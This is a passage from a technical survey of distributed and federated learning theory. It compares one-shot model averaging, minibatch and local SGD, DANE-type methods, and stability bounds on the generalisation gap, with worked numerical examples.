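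Tepavčević and colleagues tested small nodes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A pretrained network turned each image into 512 numbers, and the nodes trained a classifier on these. The nodes held 32,768 training images in total, and a server trained its own model on another 8,192. The final model was the average of all these models, each weighted by the number of images it was trained on.

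With one hidden layer, the averaged classifier reached 85.59% accuracy with 2 nodes but only 80.66% with 512 nodes, which had 64 images each. The server's own model scored 2.99 percentage points higher than the 512-node average, although the server held only a fifth of the images. A linear classifier showed the same pattern at 512 nodes, with 80.06% for the averaged model and 83.14% for the server's own.

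In their theory, too, a participant with plenty of data can do better by leaving out the models of many small nodes. Weighting by sample size is right for the variance, but the small nodes share a bias and together carry most of the weight. The experiment only partly tests this explanation. The loss of the classifier with a hidden layer is not convex in its parameters, so Jensen's inequality does not even guarantee that the averaged model does as well as the nodes' models do on average. The hidden units of different nodes also may not correspond to one another. Tepavčević and colleagues did not measure how fast the bias falls with m on these data. Training for twice as long did not remove the server's advantage.

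### Weak curvature

The bound of Zhang and colleagues contains λ in the denominator several times. Shamir and colleagues consider problems whose curvature comes from a penalty, where the best λ is of order 1/√(nm). With this λ, even the bound's leading term for the excess risk is constant, so it no longer shrinks with more data.

Their one-dimensional counterexample shows that a better proof could not have rescued the method. For any m ≥ 9 and any curvature λ below 1/(9√m), they use the loss

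ℓ(w, z) = λ(½w² + eʷ) − zw

where z follows a standard normal distribution. Setting the slope of a node's empirical risk to zero gives

w + eʷ = x/(λ√m)

where x is again a standard normal number, different for each node. The left-hand side grows exponentially for positive w but only linearly for negative w. For m = 1,000 and λ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 31.6x. A node with x = 1 finds w = 3.3, and a node with x = −1 finds w = −31.6. The average of the two is −14, while the best model is w⋆ = −0.57.

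A local model's bias is thus as large as its typical error, so averaging the models from any number of nodes still leaves an excess risk of order 1/(λm). The pooled ERM has an excess risk of order 1/(λnm).

Shamir and colleagues also prove that the subsampling correction does not solve the problem. It assumes a bias of order 1/m, but here, as in the example with the kink, the bias is of order 1/√m. Training on a share r of the data therefore multiplies the bias by 1/√r instead of 1/r, and the corrected average retains a fraction 1/(1 + √r) of the original bias, or two thirds for r = ¼. On three real datasets split over 64 machines, the corrected average was in some cases substantially worse on test data than the pooled solution.

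When nodes need a penalty, both natural choices of its strength λ can fail. A λ of order 1/√m suits each node's own data, but it can shift all the local models in the same direction and leave an error of order 1/√m that averaging does not remove. A λ of order 1/√(nm) suits the pooled data, but it gives the local problems so little curvature that they can behave like the counterexample. These are worst cases. A logistic regression with plenty of data in every direction gets curvature from the data itself and depends little on the penalty.

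### Many parameters

Even an unbiased local model can lose accuracy when it has many parameters. Rosenblatt and Nadler study linear models in which d and m grow together with a fixed ratio κ = d/m below 1. For least squares with normally distributed inputs and a correct model, a node's squared error is proportional to κ/(1 − κ). Averaging divides this by n. The pooled ERM has a ratio of κ/n instead of κ, so

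(squared error of the average)/(squared error of the pooled ERM) = (1 − κ/n)/(1 − κ)

which is close to 1/(1 − κ) for many nodes. With 100 examples per parameter, averaging costs 1%. With five, a common rule of thumb for the minimum, it costs 25%, and with two it doubles the squared error.

The extra error is variance, not bias, and it arises because each node uses some of its data to fit the d parameters separately. If κ stays the same as nodes join, the averaged error still falls as 1/√(nm), but with a larger constant. If a fixed dataset is split over more machines, κ rises in proportion to the number of machines. When κ is small, other loss functions and noise distributions give a similar loss of accuracy, between 0.9 and 1.8 times that of least squares in the cases that Rosenblatt and Nadler calculate.

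In their simulations, averaging reduced accuracy only slightly for linear regression, but substantially for logistic regression and a non-linear regression unless each node had many examples per parameter. Their expansion for a fixed number of parameters gives one reason. The average has a bias of order 1/m, which is n times the pooled ERM's bias of order 1/(nm). For a correct linear model, both biases are zero.

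### Sending something better than the finished model

The failures above come from averaging minimisers, not from communicating only once. In the misspecified least-squares problem, the pooled ERM is the sum of all Z⁴ divided by the sum of all Z². If each node sends its own two sums instead of their ratio, a single exchange gives the exact pooled ERM. Least squares with d parameters works the same way, but each node must send about d²/2 numbers instead of d, which is about half a million for 1,000 parameters.

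*A review of distributed statistical inference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method by Liu and Ihler for fitting probability distributions. It finds the single distribution closest overall to the n fitted ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of averaging their parameters. For full exponential families, which include many standard distributions, this gives exactly the model that pooled training would give.

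For general convex losses there is no such short summary. Sharifnassab and colleagues consider the extreme case in which every node has a single example. Half the nodes have the loss w² + w³/6 and half have (w − 1)² + (w − 1)³/6, for w between 0 and 1. Each node minimises its own loss at either 0 or 1, so the average of their models tends to 0.5, but the average loss is lowest at w = 0.436. The error in w stays above 0.06 for any number of nodes.

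Their remedy is to send gradients at points that many nodes have in common. Gradients, unlike minimisers, are right on average at any fixed point. The method works as follows:

1. Each node trains on half of its examples and rounds the result to a coarse grid, whose spacing is about 1/√m up to a logarithm.
2. It picks a random point near that grid point, from one of several finer and finer grids. With the other half of its examples it computes the gradient there, or rather the difference from the gradient at the neighbouring point one level coarser.
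3. The server finds the coarse grid point that most nodes reported. Nearly all the local models lie close to w⋆, so w⋆ is almost certainly close to this point.
4. Around it, the server averages the reported differences and adds them up level by level, which gives an estimate of the population gradient on the finest grid. The output is the point where this gradient is smallest.

Each message takes only about d·log(nm) bits, the same order as sending a model. Up to logarithms, the error is

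1/( n^(1/max(d,2))·√m )

This method's error goes to zero as the number of nodes grows, even if each node has only one example. With one or two parameters, the error is of order 1/√(nm), as good as training on the pooled data. In simulations with two parameters and one example per node, its error kept falling as the number of nodes grew from 10,000 to a million, while the error of plain averaging did not.

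The benefit of extra nodes shrinks quickly as the number of parameters d grows. Ignoring logarithms and constants, 10,000 nodes reduce the error of a single node by a factor of 100 for d = 2, by 2.5 for d = 10 and by 1.1 for d = 100. An earlier paper by the same three researchers proves a lower bound showing that no method with messages of this length can do better in general. Plain averaging still achieves 1/√(nm) in any fixed number of dimensions if the second derivatives of the loss are well behaved and n is at most about m. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which assumes only that the slope of the loss changes at a bounded rate.

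For such well-behaved losses, one more exchange after averaging reduces the error further. Huang and Huo (2015), in *A Distributed One-Step Estimator*, send the averaged model back to the nodes, collect their gradients and second derivatives at that point, and take one Newton step, which moves to the minimum of the resulting quadratic approximation. This reduces the 1/m² term in the squared error to 1/m⁴, so about m³ nodes can take part instead of m.

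## How often must nodes communicate to do as well as one machine with all the data?

One-shot averaging fails when the nodes' finished models share an error. Gradients avoid this problem if all nodes compute them at the same model w, because their average is then exactly the gradient of the pooled empirical risk:

∇F̂(w) = ∇[ (1/n) Σᵢ F̂ᵢ(w) ] = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇F̂ᵢ(w)

In the line-fitting problem with two nodes, the local gradients are w and 9w − 9, and their average is 5w − 4.5. At w = 0 the nodes send 0 and −9, which average to −4.5. The pooled risk has curvature 5, so a step of size 1/5 moves w from 0 to 0.9, which is the pooled ERM, without any example leaving its node. One-shot averaging gave 0.5.

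Every bound for N examples therefore carries over to nodes that share gradients, including 2LB/√(nm) for linear predictors. The remaining question is how many rounds the nodes need. For general convex losses, they can stop at an optimisation error of order 1/√(nm) instead of reaching the exact minimum, because the sampling error is of that order anyway.

### Fresh examples and stored examples

The two ways to use the data are sample average approximation and stochastic approximation (Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues, *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, 2026).

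In sample average approximation, the nodes store their examples and can reuse them any number of times to minimise F̂. The excess risk then contains an optimisation error and the sampling errors described in the earlier sections.

In stochastic approximation, the nodes use each example once. The current model doesn't depend on examples the nodes haven't used yet, so the gradient of the loss on a new example equals, on average, the gradient of the population risk, ∇F(w). The nodes are therefore running noisy gradient descent on the population risk, and the analysis bounds the excess risk directly. On a second pass, the model already depends on the examples, so this argument no longer holds.

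One pass of stochastic gradient descent can give the same answer as empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the pooled data. For example, suppose we estimate a mean with the loss ½‖w − z‖² and use a step size of 1/k on the k-th example. After one pass, w is exactly the mean of all the examples, which is the pooled ERM solution.

### Minibatch SGD and local SGD

Suppose the nodes use each example once, over R rounds, so that each node has K = m/R new examples per round. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can use them in two ways. In minibatch SGD, a round goes as follows:

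1. All nodes start from the same model w.
2. Each node computes the gradient of the loss at w on each of its K new examples and averages them.
3. The nodes average their n results, which gives a gradient g over nK examples.
4. Every node moves to w − ηg, where η is the step size.

In local SGD, also known as federated averaging, the nodes move between exchanges:

1. All nodes start from the same model w.
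2. Each node computes the gradient on one new example, takes a step at once, and continues from its new model until it has used its K examples.
3. The nodes average their n models, and the average is the starting point of the next round.

Minibatch SGD and local SGD use the same examples and send one vector per node per round. Minibatch SGD updates the model R times, while local SGD updates each node's copy m times, but these copies drift apart between exchanges. The two methods are identical when K = 1.

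### The error after R rounds

We can bound the error of minibatch SGD with a short calculation, assuming that the population risk is convex, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most H, and that w⋆ has length at most B. Each round uses b = nm/R examples. σ² is now the variance of the gradient on one example, and E is the excess risk of the current model w.

1. The step changes the squared distance ‖w − w⋆‖² by −2ηg·(w − w⋆) + η²‖g‖².
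2. On average g equals ∇F(w), and convexity implies ∇F(w)·(w − w⋆) ≥ E.
3. The mean of ‖g‖² is at most ‖∇F(w)‖² + σ²/b, and smoothness implies ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 2HE.
4. If η is at most 1/(2H), the squared distance therefore falls on average by at least ηE − η²σ²/b.
5. The squared distance starts at no more than B² (the nodes start from w = 0) and can't become negative. Adding up the R rounds shows that the average excess risk is at most B²/(ηR) + ησ²/b.

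Choosing η as the smaller of 1/(2H) and (B/σ)√(b/R) gives

excess risk ≤ 2HB²/R + 2σB/√(nm)

for the average of the models at the start of each round. The 1/R term is the optimisation error, which remains even if every gradient is exact, because the nodes take only R steps. The other term is the statistical error of N examples, and it doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

An accelerated version keeps two sequences of models and computes each gradient at a weighted mix of them. Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2021), in *The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication*, give its error, up to a constant, as

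HB²/R² + σB/√(nm)

The two terms are equal at

R = √(HB/σ)·(nm)^¼

With H = B = σ = 1 and 100,000 examples, this is about 18 rounds, against √N ≈ 316 for the unaccelerated version. Ten times as many nodes need only 1.8 times as many rounds. If HB is 25 times σ, the nodes need five times as many rounds as when HB equals σ.

For local SGD with identical nodes, Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, list matching upper and lower bounds from earlier work. In this notation the error is of order

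HB²/m + σB/√(nm) + min{ σB/√m, (Hσ²B⁴)^⅓/(mR)^⅓ }

The last term is the error added by drift. The table gives the values of these formulas for 100 nodes with 1,000 examples each, with H = B = σ = 1 and all constants dropped.

| Rounds | One node alone | Local SGD | Minibatch SGD | Accelerated minibatch SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.031 |
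| 18 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.059 | 0.0062 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.0033 |
| 316 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.0063 | 0.0032 |

Local SGD beats plain minibatch SGD when there are fewer than about 30 communication rounds, but in that range its guarantee is no better than a single node's. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (Woodworth, 2021) notes that dozens of papers had tried to prove convergence guarantees for local SGD without showing a substantial gain over simple baselines.

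### Parallel nodes or local steps

The simple baselines turn out to be the best possible. Woodworth and colleagues prove that with identical nodes and R rounds, every method that uses K noisy gradients per node per round has, on some problem, an error of at least order

HB²/m² + σB/√(nm) + min{ HB²/(R² ln² n), σB/√m }

The theorem also caps the middle term at HB², which matters only when there is very little data or the data are very noisy. Up to the logarithm, this bound is matched by the better of two methods, accelerated minibatch SGD and accelerated SGD on a single node that ignores the other n − 1. Accelerated minibatch SGD becomes the better choice once R exceeds √(HB/σ)·m^¼, which is between five and six rounds in the table.

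So the nodes can either reach the statistical error of nm examples, with an optimisation error that local steps don't reduce, or benefit from many local steps, with the statistical error of m examples.

The proof uses a chain of parameters in which a method can find each one only after the one before it. Each noisy gradient reveals the next parameter with a probability of only about 1/K. In a round of K gradients, a node therefore finds about one new parameter, and even the node that gets furthest out of n finds only about ln n. This problem needs more than a billion parameters, and its noise can't come from the gradients of smooth losses on single examples, so we can learn little from it about ordinary logistic regression.

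The bound does not apply to quadratic risks. For these, an accelerated form of local SGD has an error of order HB²/m² + σB/√(nm), even with a single round of communication. The gradient of a quadratic is linear in w, so when each step uses a fresh example, a node's expected path is exactly the path of gradient descent without noise. The only error the nodes' models share is therefore what remains of the distance from the starting point, and averaging the models reduces the rest.

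Curvature changes both the target error and the number of rounds needed to reach it. For strongly convex risks and identical nodes, *Communication-efficient SGD* (Spiridonoff, Olshevsky and Paschalidis, 2021) bounds the excess risk of local SGD by terms of order κσ²/(λnm) and κ²σ²/(λmR), plus one for the starting point, where κ = H/λ and R is the number of rounds. The first two terms are equal at R = κn, so the number of rounds is proportional to the number of nodes and doesn't depend on m, provided that the nodes average often at the start and less often later. In a simulation where the curvature jumps at the minimum, the kind of problem on which one-shot averaging fails, n rounds gave the full gain from n nodes, but √n and n^¾ rounds did not. If the risk is twice differentiable near w⋆, a single average is enough once each node has taken enough steps.

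### When the nodes' distributions differ

Assuming identical nodes may be the wrong way to test local SGD, which often beats minibatch SGD in practice. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, give each node its own population risk Fᵢ and try to minimise the average, F.

Their example has two nodes and two parameters. Node 1's risk depends only on the first parameter, and node 2's only on the second. The best model, w⋆, is the same for both nodes, yet local SGD converges slowly. Node 1 can find the right value of the first parameter in one round, but node 2 leaves that parameter unchanged, so averaging the two models only halves the distance to w⋆ in each round, however many local steps the nodes take.

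Doubling the averaged move solves this example in one round. On other quadratic problems, local SGD has an error of order HB²/R for every choice of step size, which is no better than plain minibatch SGD. The paper also proves that no method in a broad class can guarantee an error below order HB²/R² + σB/√(nm), even if the same model is best for every node. Accelerated minibatch SGD achieves this error, so the estimate of (nm)^¼ rounds also holds for nodes with different data distributions. Minibatch SGD computes all gradients at one model, so the nodes' differences cancel in the average.

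The example works because the nodes' curvatures have nothing in common. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues therefore conjectured that local SGD would win if the second derivatives of the Fᵢ were similar. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proved a first version, for strongly convex risks. In 2026 Patel and colleagues extended it to all smooth convex risks. Let τ measure how much the nodes' curvatures differ, and ζ how large the nodes' own gradients are at w⋆. Ignoring constants, their bound for local SGD is lower than the error of minibatch SGD if K is large and

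τ ≤ H/√R, ζ ≤ HB/√R, σ ≤ HB·√(K/R)

With 18 rounds, the nodes' curvatures can differ by up to about a quarter of H. Earlier proofs required all nodes' gradients to stay close everywhere, which forces the curvatures to be identical when the risks are quadratic.

This comparison is with plain minibatch SGD, though. In the most favourable case, where there is no noise and all nodes share the same best model, accelerated minibatch SGD has an error of HB²/R². The drift term in the new bound, (Hτ²)^⅓B²/R^⅔, is smaller than that only if τ is less than H/R², which is 0.3% of H at 18 rounds.

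### Many passes over stored data

Nodes that store their examples can run accelerated gradient descent on the pooled empirical risk. With a penalty of strength λ, this takes about √(H/λ) rounds, times a factor logarithmic in the accuracy. The best λ for general convex losses is of order 1/√(nm), so the number of rounds is again of order (nm)^¼.

Even if the data are i.i.d., the nodes' stored samples give slightly different local empirical risks. With more than one local step per round, training can therefore converge to a point other than the pooled ERM, and more rounds don't correct this. In the line-fitting problem with step size 0.1, a formula of Patel, Glasgow and colleagues gives a limit of 0.9, the pooled ERM, with one local step per round, 0.84 with two, 0.71 with five and 0.61 with ten. With unlimited local steps the limit is 0.5, the one-shot average.

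Shamir and colleagues avoid this with DANE, the "distributed approximate Newton-type method". In its basic form, one iteration takes two rounds:

1. Each node sends its gradient ∇F̂ᵢ(w) at the shared model, and all nodes receive the average g = ∇F̂(w).
2. Each node tilts its own risk so that the slope at w becomes g instead of ∇F̂ᵢ(w), and then minimises it. That is, it minimises F̂ᵢ(v) − (∇F̂ᵢ(w) − g)·v + (μ/2)‖v − w‖² over v, where μ ≥ 0 limits the length of the move.
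3. The nodes average the n minimisers, which gives the next shared model.

The pooled data determine the slope g, and each node contributes only its own curvature. At the pooled ERM, g is zero and no node moves, so the pooled ERM is a fixed point of the method. For a quadratic risk with one parameter, node i moves by −g/(aᵢ + μ), where aᵢ is its curvature. Newton's method would move by −g/a, where a is the average curvature, and reach the minimum in one step.

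DANE comes closer to that when the nodes' curvatures are more similar. Suppose two nodes have curvatures 4.8 and 5.2, each 4% from the average of 5, and μ = 0. The average of 1/4.8 and 1/5.2 is 0.20032 instead of 1/5 = 0.2, so one iteration leaves 0.16% of the error, the square of 4%. In the line-fitting problem the curvatures are 1 and 9. With μ = 0, the nodes start from w = 0 and propose 4.5 and 0.5, the average is 2.5, and the iteration diverges. With μ = 4 the moves are shorter, the first iteration reaches 0.62, and each iteration leaves 31% of the error.

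With m examples per node, the local curvatures typically deviate from the pooled one by about H/√m, so the error left after an iteration is a fraction of order (H/√m)²/λ² = (H/λ)²/m. For quadratic losses, Shamir and colleagues prove that the number of iterations is of order

(H/λ)²/m

times logarithms of the dimension, the number of nodes and the accuracy. If the problem has a fixed curvature λ, this falls as the nodes collect more data, until one or a few iterations are enough.

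With a penalty of order 1/√(nm), however, λ shrinks as nodes join, while the deviations between nodes stay at order 1/√m, √n times as large as λ. DANE then needs a positive μ to converge, and each iteration removes only a fraction of order 1/n of the error. The number of iterations therefore grows in proportion to n and no longer depends on m. Accelerated gradient descent needs on the order of (nm)^¼ iterations, so DANE needs fewer only if n³ is smaller than m. With 1,000 examples per node, that means fewer than 10 nodes. For 100 hospitals with 1,000 examples each, DANE needs about 100 iterations and accelerated gradient descent about 18.

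The growth with n hardly showed in experiments by Shamir and colleagues, who trained classifiers on three datasets and counted the iterations needed to come within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum. With μ = 0, one dataset took two iterations on up to 32 machines and three on 64. The other two took five or six on up to 16 machines but failed to converge on 64. With μ = 3λ, each dataset took between 9 and 14 iterations, and the same number on 64 machines as on 2.

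Shamir and colleagues could not prove that DANE beats gradient descent for losses that aren't quadratic, but later methods have such proofs. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) reports that for convex losses, DANE+ and FedRed need of order δD²/ε rounds to reach accuracy ε, and Acc-S-DANE needs the square root of that. Here δ bounds the difference between the nodes' second derivatives, and D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. If the data are i.i.d., δ is of order 1/√m and the useful accuracy ε is of order 1/√(nm), so δ/ε is of order √n. For 100 hospitals, DANE+ and FedRed then need about √n = 10 rounds and Acc-S-DANE about n^¼ ≈ 3, and more data per hospital doesn't increase these counts.

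In *Application of Optimal Inexact Second-Order Acceleration to Distributed Stochastic Optimization*, Sokolov, Mashtaler and colleagues (2026) approximate the second derivatives of the pooled risk with those of one node, while the other nodes send only gradients. Up to logarithms, the number of rounds their method needs to reach a population error of order 1/√N is the larger of N^(1/7) and n^(1/4), or about 5 rounds for 100,000 examples on 100 nodes. This count treats the number of parameters d as fixed. The proven bound on the difference between one node's second derivatives and the pooled ones is of order √(d/m), so the guarantee weakens when a node has few examples per parameter.

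These counts are below (nm)^¼, but they don't contradict Woodworth and colleagues' lower bound, which covers only methods that receive one noisy gradient at a time and never return to an example. Returning to stored examples helps most when one model fits every example perfectly. The statistical error is then of order 1/(nm), so the optimisation error must also be that small. *The Minimax Complexity of Federated Optimization under Interpolation* (Novoselov, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each node can return to its stored examples, the optimisation error falls from HB²/R² to about HB²/(KR²), where K is the number of gradients a node computes per round. For 100 hospitals that each compute 1,000 gradients per round, this cuts the number of rounds from about √(nm) = 316 to √n = 10, up to logarithms.

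## Do the training algorithm, the network and the number of rounds change the gap?

More rounds reduce the optimisation error, but the excess risk also includes the generalisation gap of the trained model. Uniform stability, used earlier to bound the gap of the regularised ERM, also applies to a training run. If replacing one example hardly changes the final model, the model can't have adapted much to that example.

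### The gap of SGD across n nodes

Suppose the nodes start from the same model. At each step, every node picks one of its m examples at random and takes a gradient step of size η on it, and then the nodes average their models. Now replace one example on node i and repeat the run with the same random picks.

1. If node i doesn't pick the replaced example, both runs use the same examples. A gradient step on a convex loss can't move two models further apart if the gradient changes at a rate of at most H and η is at most 2/H. With one parameter, the slopes at two models a distance r apart differ by hr for some h between 0 and H, so the step changes the distance to |1 − ηh|·r, which is at most r.
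2. With probability 1/m, node i does pick the replaced example. The two gradients each have length at most L, so the step moves the node's two models apart by at most a further 2ηL.
3. Averaging over the nodes divides this by n.
4. Each step therefore adds at most 2ηL/(nm) to the expected distance, and T steps add at most 2ηLT/(nm). The loss changes by at most L times the distance.

The average gap after T steps is thus at most

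2L²ηT/(nm)

If the loss is also λ-strongly convex and η is at most 1/H, each shared step shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηλ/2. The distance therefore never exceeds 4L/(λnm), so the gap stays below 4L²/(λnm) however long the nodes train. The same bound holds for the exact ERM.

Without strong convexity, longer training raises the bound on the gap and lowers the optimisation error. If the nodes compute full gradients, the optimisation error is at most B²/(2ηT) for η ≤ 1/H, where B bounds the length of w⋆. The replaced example then has weight 1/(nm) in every step, so the bound on the gap is the same. The sum

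2L²ηT/(nm) + B²/(2ηT)

is smallest at ηT = B√(nm)/(2L), where it equals 2LB/√(nm). This matches the bound for linear predictors, but it holds for any smooth convex loss with bounded slope, in any number of dimensions.

With L = B = H = 1, the error bound for a hospital with 1,000 records is smallest at ηT ≈ 16, where it is 0.063. For 100 such hospitals training together, it is smallest at ηT ≈ 158, where it is 0.0063. If a single hospital trained for that long, the bound on its gap alone would be 0.32. Stopping early acts like a penalty, with 1/(ηT) in place of λ.

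The noise in single-example gradients adds an error of order ηL²/n, which stays within order LB/√(nm) if the step size η is at most of order (B/L)√(n/m). If the smoothness limit allows a step size of that order, about m steps, or one pass through each node's data, are enough.

### Nodes that talk only to their neighbours

In decentralised training, no server averages all the models. Instead, each node averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network, and node k gives weight P_kl to the model of node l. The weights each node gives sum to 1, as do the weights it receives. The usual measure of connectivity is the spectral gap ρ. Each averaging step multiplies the disagreement between nodes by at most 1 − ρ. If every node averages equally with all the others, ρ is 1. If 100 nodes form a ring and each gives a third of the weight to itself and to each of its two neighbours, ρ is about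 0.0013.

Published bounds disagree on whether a sparse network widens the gap. Sun, Li and Wang (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a bound with an extra term of order ηT/ρ, which more data does not reduce. Richards and Rebeschini (2020), in *Graph-Dependent Implicit Regularisation for Distributed Stochastic Subgradient Descent*, found no such term, and neither did Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm*. The table compares their results for convex, smooth losses with a bounded slope, leaving out constants and L.

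| Work | Update at each node | Largest step size | Network term in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Rebeschini | Take a gradient step, then average | 2/H | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Average and compute the gradient in parallel | 2/H | ηT/ρ |
| Le Bars and colleagues | Average and compute the gradient in parallel | 2·min P_kk/H | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Average and compute the gradient in parallel | 2/H | η²HT/ρ |

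The network-free proofs track how replacing one example at node i changes every node's model. Let r_k be the expected distance between node k's models in the runs with and without the replacement. After each step, the new r_k is at most the weighted average Σₗ P_kl·r_l of the previous distances, plus 2ηL/m if k = i. After T steps, r_k is at most 2ηL/m times the sum, over the steps, of the share of node i's model that has reached node k. This sum depends on the network, since a close neighbour of node i receives more than a distant node.

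However, the gap of node k's model is an average over all nm possible replacements across the n nodes. At every step, the shares that node k receives from all n nodes add up to 1, so averaging over i gives 2ηLT/(nm) for any network. The bound on the gap is again 2L²ηT/(nm). According to Le Bars and colleagues, this equals, including constants, the bound that Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 for one machine with nm examples.

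The order of operations affects the step size. When a node averages and computes its gradient in parallel, it evaluates the gradient at its old model, not at the average. The new model of node k is then

P_kk·[ w_k − (η/P_kk)·∇ℓ(w_k) ] + Σ_{l≠k} P_kl·w_l

The bracket is an ordinary gradient step of size η/P_kk, which doesn't push two models apart if η is at most 2P_kk/H. This limit is 2/(3H) on the ring, but only 0.02/H with equal weights on 100 nodes. Sun and colleagues allowed larger steps, but their extra term comes from their proof, which compares each node's model with the average of all models and bounds the difference. That difference matters for the optimisation error, but the gap can be bounded without controlling it.

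The network-free bound holds even if the nodes never communicate, so it can't be evidence that a sparse network learns well. In the hospital-stay example, a model trained by one hospital alone has an average gap of 0.008 on that hospital's records but only 0.00008 on the records of all 100 hospitals, because the model wasn't trained on 99% of those records. Its excess risk is still 0.004.

A sparse network makes the optimisation error fall more slowly. Richards and Rebeschini bound the excess risk by order 1/√(nm), up to logarithms, after about nm/ρ steps, where ρ is the network's spectral gap. For 100 hospitals, that is 100,000 steps if all of them average together and about 76 million on the ring. The step size must also suit the network. With the usual choice for a single machine, their guarantee worsens to 1/√(nmρ), which is about 0.087 on the ring, compared with 0.032 for one hospital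 alone by the same rough calculation.

A sparse network can shrink the gap. Le Bars and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 20 nodes with one example each, so the local gradients had no noise, and the gap was smallest when the nodes didn't communicate. With ten examples per node and noisy gradients, the network made less difference. Their refined bound is smaller when each node quickly minimises its own risk, because replacing an example has little effect when gradients are small. But minimising the local risks doesn't necessarily minimise the pooled risk.

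*Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2022) proves a stability bound for neural networks of order 1/(nm) + 1/n + (1 − ρ)². More examples per node reduce only the first term. The proof covers losses that are neither convex nor smooth, but it assumes that the differences between the models of two runs follow a normal distribution. The paper cites experiments in which validation accuracy on a ring fell as nodes joined. Slower optimisation also lowers validation accuracy, so the drop doesn't establish that the gap grew. For bounded non-convex losses that are smooth and have a bounded slope, Le Bars and colleagues prove a bound without a network term, of order T^a/(m·n^(1−a)), where a is between 0 and 1 and depends on the step sizes.

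### A guarantee for a single run

These bounds concern the average gap. Markov's inequality turns them into a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, but multiplies them by 1/δ. Wang and colleagues replace 1/δ with ln(1/δ). Their bound on the gap of the average model is, up to constants and for losses of size at most M,

M·√(ln(1/δ)/(nm)) + s·ln(nm)·ln(1/δ)

where s measures the stability of the run. It contains a network term of order L²η²HT/ρ and a data term of order L²ηT/(nm).

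With η = 1/√T and T = nm, the paper concludes that the gap is of order 1/√(nm). This does not follow, because η²T is then 1 and the network term is of order L²H/ρ however much data there is. In the paper's introductory example, with L = H = 1, the network term is 4/ρ, which is at least 4, while the data term for 100 hospitals is 0.0063.

A smaller step size restores the rate, up to a logarithmic factor. With L = B = H = 1, setting η = ρ/(nm) and T = (nm)^(3/2)/ρ makes both terms of order 1/√(nm). For 100 hospitals, this takes about 32 million steps even when every node averages with all the others.

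If the nodes use full local gradients, a simpler argument bounds the gap. The network distributes each node's model among the receiving nodes with weights that add up to 1. Replacing any one example therefore moves the average of the n models by at most 2ηLT/(nm), in every run and on every network, as long as the step size meets the limits above. With ηT of order √(nm), the general stability bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen then gives a gap of order 1/√(nm), with only a logarithmic dependence on δ and no dependence on the network.

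### What averaging finished models does to the gap

In one-shot averaging, replacing one example changes only one of the n local models, so the averaged model w̄ moves by 1/n of that model's change. Barnes and colleagues build their bounds on this factor of 1/n. If the loss is a Bregman divergence between w and z, such as the squared distance, the average gap of w̄ is exactly 1/n times the average gap of the local models on their own data.

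The same factor holds for losses with slope at most L, even if they are not convex. If a node's model lies on average within a distance s of its mean over draws of the data, the gap of the averaged model is at most 2Ls/n. If s is of order 1/√m, this bound is of order 1/(n√m). It covers only the gap. In the least-squares problem where the line was the wrong model, the gap goes to zero as the number of nodes grows, but the averaged model keeps its bias.

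Another version measures the mutual information between a node's model and its data, meaning how much the model reveals about the examples. A node that may send only b bits can't reveal more than b bits. For Bregman losses whose fluctuations are no larger than those of a normal variable with standard deviation v, Barnes and colleagues bound the average gap by

(1/n)·√( 2·ln 2·v²b/m )

With v = ½, b = 1,000 bits, m = 1,000 and n = 100, this bound is 0.006. Limiting communication therefore also limits the gap, though a model compressed into few bits may fit the data badly. For linear predictors, the result depends on an extra assumption that Barnes and colleagues checked only by simulation.

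### Do more rounds widen the gap?

With several rounds, an example that one node uses early influences the shared model and, through it, every node's later steps. Barnes and colleagues avoided this by scoring each round's model only on the examples from that round. *More Communication Does Not Result in Smaller Generalization Error in Federated Learning* (Chor, Sefidgaran and Zaidi, 2023) bounds the gap of the final model on all the data. The training is one-pass local SGD with R equal rounds, so the amount of data and the number of gradient steps stay the same as R changes.

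Their bound for Bregman losses grows with the number of rounds, as did the gap they measured in a least-squares simulation with 10 nodes, 500 examples per node and 10 inputs. *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning* (Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to general losses and algorithms. Its bound for support vector machines also grows with the number of rounds, and the measured gap grew too in experiments with ResNet-56, an image-recognition network. As rounds were added, the population risk fell more slowly than the training risk, and beyond some number of rounds the population risk could start to rise.

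This seems to conflict with the stability bound, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds R. The stability argument can be checked for local SGD with one pass over the data. The replaced example is used in a single step, which moves one node's two models apart by at most 2ηL. Later local steps don't increase this distance, and averaging the nodes' models divides it by n, whenever the averaging happens. The final models are therefore at most 2ηL/n apart, and the average gap is at most 2L²η/n for any number of rounds between 1 and m.

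For smooth convex losses, then, the gap can grow with R, but only up to a limit that doesn't depend on R. The stability bound and the simulations are compatible, because the bound limits the gap in the worst case, while the simulations measure the actual gap on particular problems. The gap should also grow with R if more rounds mainly improve the fit to the training data.

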